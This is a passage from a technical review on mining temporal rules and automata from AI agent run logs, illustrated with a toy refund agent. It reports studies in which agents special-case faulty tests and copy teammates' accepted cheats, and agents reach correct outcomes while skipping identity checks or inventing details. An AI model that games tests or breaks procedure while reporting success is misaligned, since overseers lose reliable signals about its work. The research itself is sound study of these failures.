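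Rejections are rarer and more informative, but their scope is unclear. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend that tools distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach, and not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If a supervisor at the shop stops a refund because the amount is wrong, a log of tool names shows only that somebody rejected R after V, L and C. A miner could infer a rule that forbids refunds even after a confirmation.

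### Experts and language models as judges

Experts can judge the procedure as well as the result, but they are slow. For *AGENTRX* (2026), Barke, Goyal and colleagues had annotators read 170 failed runs, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run and 62.5 hours in total. At that rate, 1,000 runs would take one person about nine working weeks. Three annotators labelled 30 of the runs independently and agreed closely on the type of failure, with an average kappa of 0.89. Experts also depend on what the log contains. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, five of the 150 runs stayed undecided because the records were inconclusive.

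A language model can apply the same instructions for a few cents per run. Those instructions determine what it measures, and it can score runs too high. In pilot tests for *OmniStepBench* (2026), a model judge gave credit for empty outputs and for runs that lacked required files. The benchmark now sends suspicious positive scores to a second model from a different family, which can set a score to zero but can't raise it. This removes some false successes but doesn't correct false failures.

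Judges do better when the violation is concrete and the evidence is in the record. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares a model judge with another benchmark's published audits of 90 runs, in which auditors checked whether agents had trained on test items or used a forbidden model. The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors ruled cheating and missed one whose training-data script was not in the record. A second scoring of the same record differed by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scoring by another model differed by 0.08, but scores this repeatable can still contain consistent labelling errors.

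### Labels for runs and labels for steps

Run 7 in the refund log, L C R M, is labeled bad as a whole, which doesn't identify the event at fault. A step label would mark the refund at position 3. The agent's mistake was leaving out V, the check of the customer's identity. That omission has no position of its own, but the refund is the first step at which it is too late to make the check. A miner given this step label can still treat L C as an acceptable beginning.

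Barke and colleagues define the critical step of a failed run in this spirit, as the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. Their system, AgentRx, tries to find it automatically. A language model first writes constraints based on the tool descriptions, the policy if there is one, and the run so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. For the shop, the guard could be "this step calls the refund tool" and the assertion "an identity check came earlier". The system checks every step against the constraints and logs each violation with its evidence. A model judge, which may overrule the constraints, then reads the run and this log and picks the step that explains the failure.

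On 39 failed τ-bench runs with a median length of 36 steps, AgentRx chose the same step as the annotators in 42.7% of cases, compared with 29.9% for the same judge without the violation log. On incident-handling runs with a median of three steps, the figures were 82.5% and 80.2%. Because more than half of the step labels on the long runs are wrong, a miner shouldn't treat them as exact, but they can help a reviewer decide where to start reading. A cheaper version of AgentRx costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

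The method also starts from runs already known to have failed, so it would never be applied to run 4. And because the definition depends on recovery, an agent that breaks a rule but still completes the task has no critical step.

### Successful runs that break the procedure

Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, which checks runs against the agent's own instructions. A language model turns the instructions and tool descriptions into a list of rules, and may include only rules that the text states explicitly. For an airline agent, it produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. AgentPex also predicts a plan of tool calls from the customer's request. Further model calls then compare the run with the rules and the plan, at a cost of about two cents per run.

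AgentPex checked 424 τ²-bench runs by three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect benchmark score in 58 runs, but 48 of these (83%) contained at least one violation. People checked 13 of AgentPex's reports about replies and found no false alarms.

The 83% includes many trivial cases. In 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. Other violations depart only from the predicted plan. In one run, the agent cancelled the correct two reservations but skipped the plan's step of looking them up again afterwards. A few violations are as serious as a missing V in the refund log. In seven cases across all its runs, successful or not, o4-mini changed an account without authenticating the customer.

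Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if the agent reaches the right final state but violates a requirement along the way. They ran three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, four times per task, and a model judge checked six requirements. Four concern integrity: the agent's actions must comply with policy, its statements about policy must be correct, its claims must match what it did, and it must report data accurately. The other two require the agent to respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions.

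Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. On the retail tasks, counting only clean successes lowered GPT-5's success rate from 0.79 to 0.58 and Mistral-Large-3's from 0.68 to 0.16. Kimi-K2-Thinking's rate fell less, from 0.61 to 0.27, which put it ahead of Mistral. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. They didn't search the remaining successes in the same way for violations the judge had missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

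A miner that works with tool calls would detect only some of these violations. In the airline runs, forbidden actions made up 24% to 35% of violations, depending on the model. Most of the others were things the agent told the customer, such as invented flight details or misquoted rules, and an alphabet of tool names has no events for such statements.

### Labelling by procedure

The obvious fix is to label runs by whether the agent followed the procedure. If the shop checks its log against the written policy, it relabels run 4 as bad. Each of the three rules then holds in all four good runs that contain a refund and fails in one of the three bad runs. The full policy holds in every good run and in no bad run, and a miner could recover it.

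But the shop can only do this because it already has the rule. It used ¬R W C to produce the labels, and mining returns the same rule. Systems that label by procedure also need rules in advance. AgentPex takes its rules from the agent's prompt. Elkoussy and Perez score a run, without a judge, by the weighted share of temporal rules it satisfies, and in their benchmark they derive those rules from a reference run of each task. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their two policy checks require an explicit policy and don't cover unwritten expert norms. Labels based on an incomplete policy also miss violations of the rules it leaves out. If the shop had written down only the rules about V and L, it would still label run 4 as good.

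Expert annotation partly solves this problem, because people can often recognise a violation before they have put the rule into words. A clerk who reads run 4 may object that nobody asked the customer, even if no document requires it. That label adds information missing from both the policy and the database. Cao and colleagues suggest learning implicit norms from expert demonstrations or preferences for this reason. Reading each run takes about 20 minutes, and the method works only if the clerk judges the agent's conduct and isn't swayed by the correct refund.

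### When accepted cheating spreads

Without reliable labels, a miner can treat common behaviour as correct. This assumption is most plausible when mistakes are rare and agents make them independently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see each other's work. The 17 preregistered experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, where an agent is one model session in one round.

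Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise.

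When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents did. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

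Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a model reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

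Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the rest cheated in 2%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

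The effect isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates in deployed systems may be quite different.

Vaid didn't mine any rules, but the results suggest that where accepted cheating spreads, a miner that relies on majority behavior can mistake it for the norm. Suppose 100 agents in a team meet a failing test T, and 94 of them respond by special-casing it, an event S. The rule G(T → F S), "whenever a test fails, the agent special-cases it", has support 100 and confidence 0.94. If the automatic check labels the runs, the 94 cheating runs count as good and the six honest ones as bad, so the rule has confidence 1 among the good runs. Collecting more runs from the same team wouldn't correct this,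 because many of them may contain copies of one cheat. To count a cheat and its copies as a single piece of evidence, the miner would need a log that shows which earlier work each agent had seen.

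## Mining rules from runs without failure labels

Methods that learn formulas from good and bad runs together need runs labelled as failures. Without those labels, a miner can only look for regularities. It can count how often each candidate rule holds, condense the runs into an automaton, or find steps that every successful run includes. Some of these methods use every run, on the assumption that most are correct, while others use only runs that passed some check.

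### Filling in templates

Template miners work in five steps:

1. The user picks one or more templates, such as precedence (no B before the first A) and response (after every A comes a B).
2. The miner fills the blanks with every pair of events in the alphabet.
3. It checks each resulting rule against the runs and computes its support and confidence.
4. It discards the rules that score below a threshold.
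5. It removes rules that follow from the remaining ones.

An alphabet of n events gives about n² candidates per template, as *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) notes. If the two events must differ, the five events of the refund log give 20 precedence rules and 20 response rules. Here are nine of these 40, scored on all eight runs without regard to the labels:

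| Rule | Support | Confidence | In the written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V before R | 7 | 6/7 | yes |
| L before R | 7 | 6/7 | yes |
| C before R | 7 | 6/7 | yes |
| V before C | 6 | 5/6 | no |
| L before C | 6 | 5/6 | no |
| V before L | 7 | 4/7 | no |
| after V, eventually R | 7 | 6/7 | no |
| after C, eventually R | 6 | 6/6 | no |
| after R, eventually M | 7 | 7/7 | no |

The three policy rules have the same score because exactly one run breaks each. The rule that an email follows every refund has a perfect score, but it only describes a habit of the agent, since the policy makes the email optional.

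At a threshold of 0.9, five of the 40 rules remain: R after C, and M after each of the other four events. None of them is in the policy. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 adds all three policy rules and seven more that are not in the policy. No threshold keeps the policy rules and excludes the email habit, because the habit scores higher than they do.

The threshold allows for mistakes in the runs. Yang, Evans and colleagues introduced it in *Perracotta* (2006) because their earlier miner kept only rules with no violations, so one bug in a test program could hide an important rule. Their main template, "alternating", requires P and S to take strict turns, as in P S P S. Applied to C and R, it would allow one refund per confirmation, whereas precedence allows any number of refunds after the first confirmation.

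Perracotta scores a long trace by cutting it into pieces, each made of some P's followed by some S's, and computing the share of pieces that are exactly P S. If a program allocates and frees memory correctly 99 times and then allocates it once without freeing it, the score is 99/100. The miner keeps a table with a small automaton for every pair of events. Each new event changes only one row and one column, so even traces with millions of events are manageable.

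Yang and colleagues mined 17 traces of the Windows kernel and its core components, with 5.8 million events in total, and a threshold of 0.90 left 7,611 rules. They then applied two filters. One removed pairs in which the first function calls the second, directly or indirectly, since such an order is obvious from the code. The other kept pairs with similar names, such as a function that acquires a lock and one that releases it. The filters reduced the list to 142 rules, 56 of which looked useful when the researchers read them. They gave ten of the mined rules to a program verifier, which found a previously unknown deadlock in the Windows file system.

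These filters don't carry over well to agents. Tools that a model calls one after another usually don't call each other, so the first filter would remove little. The second would remove too many rules. It scores two names by doubling the number of words they share and dividing by the total number of words in both. Tools called `verify_identity` and `issue_refund` share no words, so their score is 0 and the filter would remove the rule about identity checks.

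Like Ammons and colleagues, Yang and colleagues assume that mistakes are rare in a tested program. If most runs of an agent share a mistake, mining with a high threshold will keep the mistake as a rule.

### Writing new templates

Perracotta's templates are built into the program. *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner* (Lemieux and Beschastnikh, 2015) describes Texada, a miner that lets the user write any formula of temporal logic as a template or choose one of the 67 that come with it. The template for precedence is ¬y W x, as in the refund log. From four short traces of a queue, Texada finds that `enqueue` always comes before `dequeue`, which is the order the queue's users should follow.

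Lemieux and Beschastnikh also used Texada to mine 87 traces of a stack, a data structure in which a program pushes items on top and pops them off again. In every trace, a pop comes before the first push. No one would require this of a stack, since there is nothing to pop until something has been pushed. Further queries suggested that the code checks for an empty stack, which would make the early pops harmless. They found Texada useful when they already had a precise idea of the rules they were looking for, and warn that correct and incorrect rules may otherwise be hard to tell apart.

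By default, Texada requires a confidence of 1 but no minimum support, so its output can include rules that hold only vacuously. Users can turn on an option to exclude these rules.

### What the score counts

Texada calculates confidence from points in a trace rather than whole runs. For a response rule, confidence is the share of occurrences of the first event that are followed by the second. Suppose an agent issues 100 refunds in one long run, emailing the customer after each, and then issues one refund in each of ten short runs without sending an email. The rule "after a refund, eventually an email" has confidence 100/110, or 0.91, when counted by occurrence, but only 1/11, or 0.09, when counted by run.

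Many process miners use Declare, a standard library of templates. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* notes that the literature defines support and confidence in two ways. In *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019), support is the share of triggering events that satisfy the rule, and confidence is that share multiplied by the share of runs with a triggering event. The Declare miner in *Mining Local Process Models* (2016) instead uses the share of all runs in which the rule holds.

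For "C before R" in the refund log, this gives three different scores:

- Among the runs with a refund, the rule holds in 6/7, or 0.86.
- Multiplied by the 7/8 of runs that contain a refund, the score is 0.75.
- Among all runs, including run 5, which has no refund, the rule holds in 7/8, or 0.875.

A threshold of 0.8 would drop the rule under the middle definition and keep it under the other two. It helps to check what another miner counts before copying its threshold.

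Lowering the threshold until the wanted rules appear can also be a problem, because it lets in too many others. *Mining Local Process Models* describes a business log in which a Declare miner with a threshold of 80% still misses the order of two events that another method found. When the threshold is low enough to include that ordering, the miner returns too many rules to be useful.

### Removing implied rules

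Removing implied rules shortens the output, but it can also delete policy rules and leave regularities in how the agent happens to work. In the refund log, a threshold of 0.8 keeps "V before C", "L before C" and "C before R". Together they imply "V before R" and "L before R", two of the three policy rules, so a miner that removes implied rules deletes both. The remaining rules forbid C V L R M, which the policy allows. If a reviewer then strikes out "V before C" as unnecessary, the requirement for an identity check before a refund is also lost, unless the miner restores "V before R".

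Declare miners have a similar problem with strict and loose versions of a rule. *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) arranges the templates in a hierarchy in which stricter rules imply looser ones. A stricter rule can never score higher than a looser one it implies, but the two can tie. In the refund log, C comes directly before R in six of the seven runs with a refund, so "C directly before R" ties with "C before R". If a miner removed the looser rule, the remaining rule would forbid the agent from looking anything up between the confirmation and the refund.

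Perracotta's version of this step is safer because it joins A, B and C into a chain only if all three pairs alternate, so the chain contains the same information as the three rules. On JBoss, a Java application server, this step and the filter for function calls cut 490 rules to 41, arranged in 16 chains. The longest chain nearly matches a diagram in the official specification for transactions, but according to that specification, the diagram shows one typical scenario and isn't prescriptive.

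### What Gold's theorem rules out

More data would not necessarily solve these problems. Gold's theorem, from 1967, concerns a learner that receives an endless series of examples from an unknown language. Every sequence in the language eventually appears, and no others do. The learner guesses the language after each example, and it succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, as the class of regular languages does.

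A version of the refund agent shows why. Suppose every permitted run consists of some order lookups, a refund and an email, and the miner must infer whether the shop limits the number of lookups. We first give it runs with one lookup until it outputs "at most one", which it must eventually do because that could be the real limit. We then add runs with two lookups until it outputs "at most two", and so on. The resulting series contains runs with every number of lookups, so the correct answer is "no limit", but the miner keeps changing its answer forever. A miner that outputs "no limit" early avoids this but is wrong whenever a limit exists.

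The theorem therefore rules out a general method guaranteed to recover the full set of permitted runs from good runs alone, but a smaller class may still be learnable. For example, a miner can start with all 40 candidate rules above and cross out each one that a run breaks. Under Gold's conditions, it eventually keeps exactly the rules that every permitted run satisfies.

Agent logs don't meet these conditions. They contain forbidden runs, which is why miners need thresholds. They also lack many permitted runs, because an agent may never do something it is allowed to do. If the refund agent always sends an email, no run contradicts the rule that it must, so collecting more runs won't rule it out.

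### From a prefix tree to an automaton

According to *Mining Past-Time Temporal Rules*, a mined automaton usually expresses the whole behaviour of a system. A template rule, by contrast, constrains only the events it names. Most methods for mining automata start with a prefix tree, in which each state stands for one sequence of events that begins a run. The six runs labelled good in the refund log give a tree with 14 states, including the start state. Runs 1 and 2 follow the same path, V L C R M, and run 4 leaves that path after V L.

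A prefix tree accepts only the sequences it was built from, so the miner has to merge states to accept new ones. The k-Tails algorithm merges two states if the same next k steps can follow both. Alergia, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used for their hacking agent, merges states whose next steps have statistically compatible probabilities. Other algorithms use bad runs to decide which merges are safe, and do badly without them. On one dataset of coding runs, Cho and colleagues found that the RPNI algorithm still had 59,510 states when it reached its time limit, while EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence.

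Cho and colleagues use a much simpler rule. They merge all states that the same event leads to, so the current state depends only on the last event. An alphabet of n events always gives n + 1 states, one for each event and one for the start. They then drop every transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only one leaving its state.

For the six good runs, this gives six states and ten transitions:

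| From | To, with the number of occurrences |
|---|---|
| start | V (4), L (2) |
| V | L (4), C (2) |
| L | V (2), C (2), R (1), M (1) |
| C | R (4) |
| R | M (5) |

The two bad runs were not part of the miner's input. Run 7 is L C R M. The agent never checked the customer's identity, but the automaton replays the whole run because it has transitions from the start to L, from L to C, from C to R and from R to M. It also replays all of run 8, V C R M, so both runs have replay fitness 1.

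This happens because the automaton can join pieces of different runs. It gets the step from the start to L from runs 3 and 6, where V comes next, and the step from L to C from runs 1 and 2, where V came earlier. State L does not record whether V has occurred.

Dropping rare transitions makes the problem worse. The steps from L to R and from L to M each occur once, in runs 4 and 5. Without them, run 4 replays only two of its four events and run 5 only two of its three. Run 4 should replay poorly because it breaks the policy despite its label, but run 5 doesn't break the policy. The bad runs still replay in full because each of their steps is common.

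An automaton with more memory would reject both bad runs. If each state recorded the set of events so far, the six good runs would give ten states, and the bad runs would fail at their second event, because no good run reaches C without both V and L. But the number of possible states doubles with each additional event type, and the automaton would also reject V C L R M, a permitted order that doesn't appear in the good runs. The template "V before R" also detects the missing identity check in run 7, and checking it only requires tracking whether V has occurred before R.

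### Automata from twelve datasets

On real logs, Cho and colleagues' method produces small automata that fit new runs very well. Their twelve datasets cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and other tasks, and contain 184 to 8,337 runs each. The automata have 7 to 43 states and take at most about a tenth of a second to build in the reported timings. Cho and colleagues built each automaton from 80% of the runs, and when they replayed the other 20% on it, the fitness was at least 0.997.

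They also give a bound on how many runs this takes. Suppose the full automaton has r transitions and each of them appears in a run with probability at least p. Then N independent runs contain all of them with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

For the coding dataset SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 693 runs. It applies to what the agent does, whether or not the agent should do it.

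An automaton this small could fit every run by allowing any sequence, so Cho and colleagues tested it on altered runs. Across eight datasets, it rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. It was weakest when they deleted a single event. On the three customer-service datasets from τ²-bench, it rejected between 61% and 80% of runs with one deletion. Runs 7 and 8 of the refund log have this kind of deletion, since they are run 3 without V and run 1 without L. For a shop that worries about skipped checks, the single-deletion test is the most important one.

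Much of what the automaton captures comes from agents taking turns with users and tools. In the τ²-bench retail data, for example, the tool's output always follows the call `get_order_details`. Such regularities are useful for prediction. Cho and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini the automaton's next-step probabilities and common continuations, and asked it to predict an agent's next action. On all eight datasets, it did better with these than with workflows extracted from successful runs, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points.

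Replay fitness alone predicts failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, because failing runs replay as well as successful ones. Cho and colleagues therefore used the automaton to compute other features, such as how often a run visits each state, how long the messages in that state are, how often errors occur and how improbable the transitions are. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.94 on nine datasets, including 0.89 on one whose labels mark runs as safe or unsafe. The classifier needs labelled runs for training, so only the automaton comes from unlabelled data. The automaton may contribute less than these scores suggest. In a comparison on SWE-agent using the same simple classifier, features of the plain event sequence scored 0.793 and features from the automaton scored 0.813.

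The online monitor is less convincing. It raises an alarm during a run if the agent loops too much or visits too few different states. On SWE-agent, it raised the alarm after 32% of the run on average. It caught 95.5% of failing runs, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of those two figures) of 0.904. But 84.3% of the runs in this dataset fail, so a monitor that flags every run would score 0.914. Cho and colleagues report this and point to a fairer measure, the AUROC after a quarter of the run, which is 0.66. On the retail tasks, only 31% of the alarms were correct, slightly fewer than if the monitor had flagged runs at random.

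### One automaton for four models

The τ²-bench data contain runs of the same tasks by four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one automaton per domain from all four models' runs, and each automaton replays every model's runs in its domain with fitness 1.000. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of steps more than the model does. If so, a mined rule may describe the harness rather than anyone's intention.

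The perfect score overstates the similarity, because each model contributed runs to the automaton. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another's on it. Average fitness is then 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. These values are still high, but an automaton that remembers only the last event is easy to satisfy. The models use the transitions with different frequencies, and the average AUROC of a failure predictor trained on one model's runs falls from 0.877 to 0.786 when it is applied to another's.

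Successful and failed runs on τ²-bench also produce automata with the same structure, differing only in how often each transition occurs. If the shop mined separate automata from its good and bad runs, it might find no structural difference to turn into a rule. The structure does differ on SWE-agent, where successful runs use only 9 of the 25 states and failed runs use all of them. But most of the extra states come from rare forms of tool output and don't correspond to anything a policy would forbid.

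### Process mining on agent runs

Process-mining tools can also produce a model of the whole workflow, usually as a Petri net, a diagram that can show steps happening in parallel. Cho and colleagues applied three standard miners to the agent datasets. Models from the oldest, the Alpha Miner, could replay at most 63% of the events. Those from the Heuristic Miner and the Inductive Miner replayed at least 95%, but they also allow many sequences that never occur in the logs. On a scale where 1 means a model allows nothing beyond the log, they averaged 0.45 and 0.25 respectively. The extreme case is a "flower model", in which any event can follow any other, so it contains no rules about order that a run could violate.

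*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) uses process mining to find the recurring steps of an agent system and compare what happens at each. In one example, an orchestrating agent consults two checking agents and then decides whether to grant access. The miner reduces the system's runs to a diagram with three nodes. The log doesn't record which decisions are correct, so the method groups the final answers by similarity. In 58 runs, the system allowed access unless the person was both unauthorised and untrusted. In 37 runs it apologised and refused, and three other answers occurred once each.

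A user then picked the group of 58 as the desirable outcome. That choice supplied the labels missing from the log and took far less work than reading 98 runs. But the user judged the whole group by a short description that a language model wrote from three sample runs. If some of the 58 runs reached the right answer without consulting the checking agents, they were labeled desirable too.

### Steps that no successful run skips

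In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) use dominator analysis, a technique from compilers, to look for the steps that a successful run needs. In a graph of states, d dominates s if every path from the start to s goes through d, so every path from the start to the final state goes through all the states that dominate it.

Their system works with agents that operate a computer through its screen, and proceeds as follows:

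1. It records between two and ten successful runs as sequences of screenshots and actions.
2. It merges screenshots that show the same state. Simple image comparisons settle the clear cases, and a language model decides whether the differences in the others matter.
3. It finds the states that dominate the final state and keeps them as essential.
4. It checks whether a new run contains the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state. Extra states in between are allowed.

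In one example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for some text. The Start menu, the launch, the main window, the search dialog and the results appear in every run, so they count as essential. A loading screen that appears in only some runs is treated as optional. This rule handles timing differences well, but it also turns any shared habit into a requirement. If every recorded run opens the editor through the Start menu, a new run that opens it from the command line fails the check, even if it finds the text.

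Sharma, Mittal and Hu tested the system on 28 runs involving a VS Code extension. They used three successful runs for training and the other 25 for testing. Of these 25, 11 succeeded, 11 failed because of a bug in the product, and three failed because the agent made a mistake. The system correctly classified all 25 as successes or failures. The agent's own reports were right in only 82.2% of cases.

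The system was much worse at explaining the failures than at detecting them. It identified the cause in 8 of the 11 runs with a product bug and in one of the three with an agent mistake. Engineers need this distinction to decide whether to repair the product or run the test again. The perfect detection is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers simulated the bug by leaving the extension out. All 11 bug runs therefore test the same fault, which is likely to change what appears on the screen. Sharma, Mittal and Hu acknowledge that the artificial scenario and small samples limit what the results show.

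The outcome also depends on how the system merges states. If it merges the states of the five good runs of the refund log that contain a refund (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) by event name, as in the automaton above, R dominates the final M because every path to M now goes through it. V does not dominate M, because the graph contains the path L R M, which starts like run 3 and continues like run 4. This path also avoids C. L does not dominate M either, because the path V C R M avoids it. Only R and M therefore come out as essential, although all five runs contain V and L.

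Leaving out run 4, whose label is wrong, makes C essential but not V or L, because the graph still has a path without V (L C R M) and one without L (V C R M). Listing the events that occur in all five runs would have done better, since that list contains V, L, R and M.

Screenshots may contain more information than event names. If the shop's screen shows a tick for each completed check, it looks the same after V and L whichever came first, and looks different if one is missing. Every path to a refund then goes through the screen with both ticks, so the system would classify both checks as essential. It would still fail a run in which the agent makes every check and issues the refund but sends no email, because all the training runs end with an email.

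## Mining rules that separate good runs from bad ones

The automaton mined from the good runs of the refund log also accepts runs 7 and 8, because the miner had no examples of runs to reject. With those two runs as bad examples, the miner can search for a rule that they break and the good runs follow. A separating formula is a formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad run.

Researchers usually look for the smallest formula that separates the good runs from the bad ones. The size of a formula is the number of event names and operators in it, so F V has size 2 and X ¬C has size 3. If size didn't matter, the problem would be trivial. A formula can describe any finite run exactly by listing its events in order, and joining such descriptions of all the good runs with "or" separates them from the bad ones. But that formula would reject every new run that isn't identical to one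 of the good runs.

A separating formula exists unless the same sequence appears among both the good and the bad runs. If the sequences contain only tool names, for example, a run that refunds the wrong order can look exactly like run 1. The shop then needs a finer alphabet or a method that tolerates some errors.

Bathie and colleagues note that finding the smallest formula is NP-complete even for restricted parts of LTLf. A program can check a proposed formula quickly, but no known method finds the smallest one in polynomial time. Trying all formulas soon becomes impractical. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that their number grows about sevenfold with each unit of size.

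### Searching for a small formula

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, reduced the search to a series of satisfiability problems. Such a problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of constraints. For each size n, starting from 1, a program sets up variables for three kinds of facts:

- which event name or operator stands at each of the n places in the formula
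- which places each operator applies to
- whether the part of the formula that starts at a given place is true at a given position of a given run

The constraints connect these facts. For example, if place 2 holds ¬ and applies to place 1, place 2 must be true exactly where place 1 is false. Further constraints require the whole formula to be true at position 1 of every good run and false at position 1 of every bad run. If a solver finds an assignment that satisfies the constraints, the program reads the formula from it. Otherwise, no separating formula of size n exists, and the program tries n + 1. On the refund log, the program finds no separating formula of size 1 or 2, then finds X ¬C at size 3.

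This method guarantees the smallest formula but becomes slow as formulas and logs grow. Neider and Gavran's second algorithm combines the solver with decision trees. It can handle hundreds of runs, but its formulas may be larger than necessary.

Scarlet, the tool by Raha and colleagues, is faster because it searches only part of LTLf. It starts from "directed" formulas, which fix the order of the events they mention. For example, F(V ∧ F X C) means that V occurs and C occurs later. Scarlet extends a formula only with events that the recorded runs contain at suitable positions, then joins promising formulas with ∧ and ∨. It keeps the first separating formula it finds and searches for smaller ones until it reaches its time limit.

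In a test on 256 sets of runs, with 15 minutes for each, Scarlet timed out on 13 sets and Neider and Gavran's tool, Flie, on 85. On the sets that every tool finished, Scarlet's formulas had an average size of 3.21 and Flie's 3.07. But Scarlet gains speed by leaving out the operator U, and with it W, so it can't return the shop's rule ¬R W V, "no refund before an identity check".

Bolt, the tool by Bathie and colleagues, includes U. It builds formulas up to size 8 out of smaller ones and records where in each run they are true. When several formulas are true at exactly the same positions in every run, it keeps only one. If no formula separates the good runs from the bad ones, Bolt stops adding temporal operators and only combines the existing formulas with ∧ and ∨. For this step, it needs only one bit per formula and run, to record whether the formula is true of the run. Choosing the right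 combination is the Boolean set cover problem, which is also NP-complete, so Bolt keeps only the 100 most promising combinations of each size. If that fails, it splits the runs into smaller groups and combines the solutions.

For some formulas and the refund log, the bits are:

| Formula | Size | Good runs 1–6 | Bad runs 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F V | 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 |
| F L | 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 |
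| ¬R W V | 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 |
| ¬R W L | 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 |
| ¬R W C | 4 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 |
| X ¬C | 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 |

F V excludes run 7 and F L excludes run 8, so F V ∧ F L separates the runs. But ¬R W V has the same bits as F V, and ¬R W L the same as F L. At this stage, Bolt discards a formula if it finds another that is no larger and classifies at least the same runs correctly. It would therefore discard both of the shop's rules in favour of F V and F L. (On this log it wouldn't get that far, because it would already have returned X ¬C.)

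Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet on 15,595 tasks with a limit of 60 seconds each. Bolt solved 14,374 of them and Scarlet 11,468. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on 70% of the tasks, and its formula was at least as small in 98%. It also found much larger formulas than Scarlet, which isn't reliable above size 15. Bolt's weakest results against Scarlet were on formulas that require several events to all occur, in any order. It solved 1,082 of those 1,800 tasks, while Scarlet solved 1,304.

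The runs in these benchmarks come from known formulas, but a tool solves a task by returning any formula that separates the good runs from the bad ones, even if it isn't the original. Raha and colleagues point out that if a benchmark draws runs at random and labels them with a formula, a much smaller formula often separates them too. They designed another way of generating runs partly for this reason, but a team that mines its own logs can't choose how its runs arise.

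### Three formulas for the refund log

X ¬C, "the second event is not a confirmation", is the smallest formula that separates the refund log. It does so by accident. Both bad runs lack one of the two checks, so the confirmation comes second instead of third. Two larger formulas are closer to the policy:

| Formula | Size | A run it wrongly allows | A run it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ¬C | 3 | R M | V C L R M |
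| F V ∧ F L | 5 | C R V L M | L M |
| (¬R W V) ∧ (¬R W L) | 9 | V L R M | none |

F V ∧ F L requires both checks but allows the agent to make them after the refund. It also requires them in runs without a refund, where the policy doesn't require them. The third formula expresses two of the three intended rules, and the wrong label on run 4 rules out the remaining rule.

One argument for preferring small formulas is that there are few of them, so a small formula is unlikely to fit a large and varied log by chance. This argument is weaker for the refund log, which has only six different sequences. More importantly, the smallest formula omits every condition that isn't needed to classify the runs. In this log, the check comes first in every run that contains both a check and a refund, so F V ∧ F L classifies every run correctly without specifying their order or even requiring a refund.

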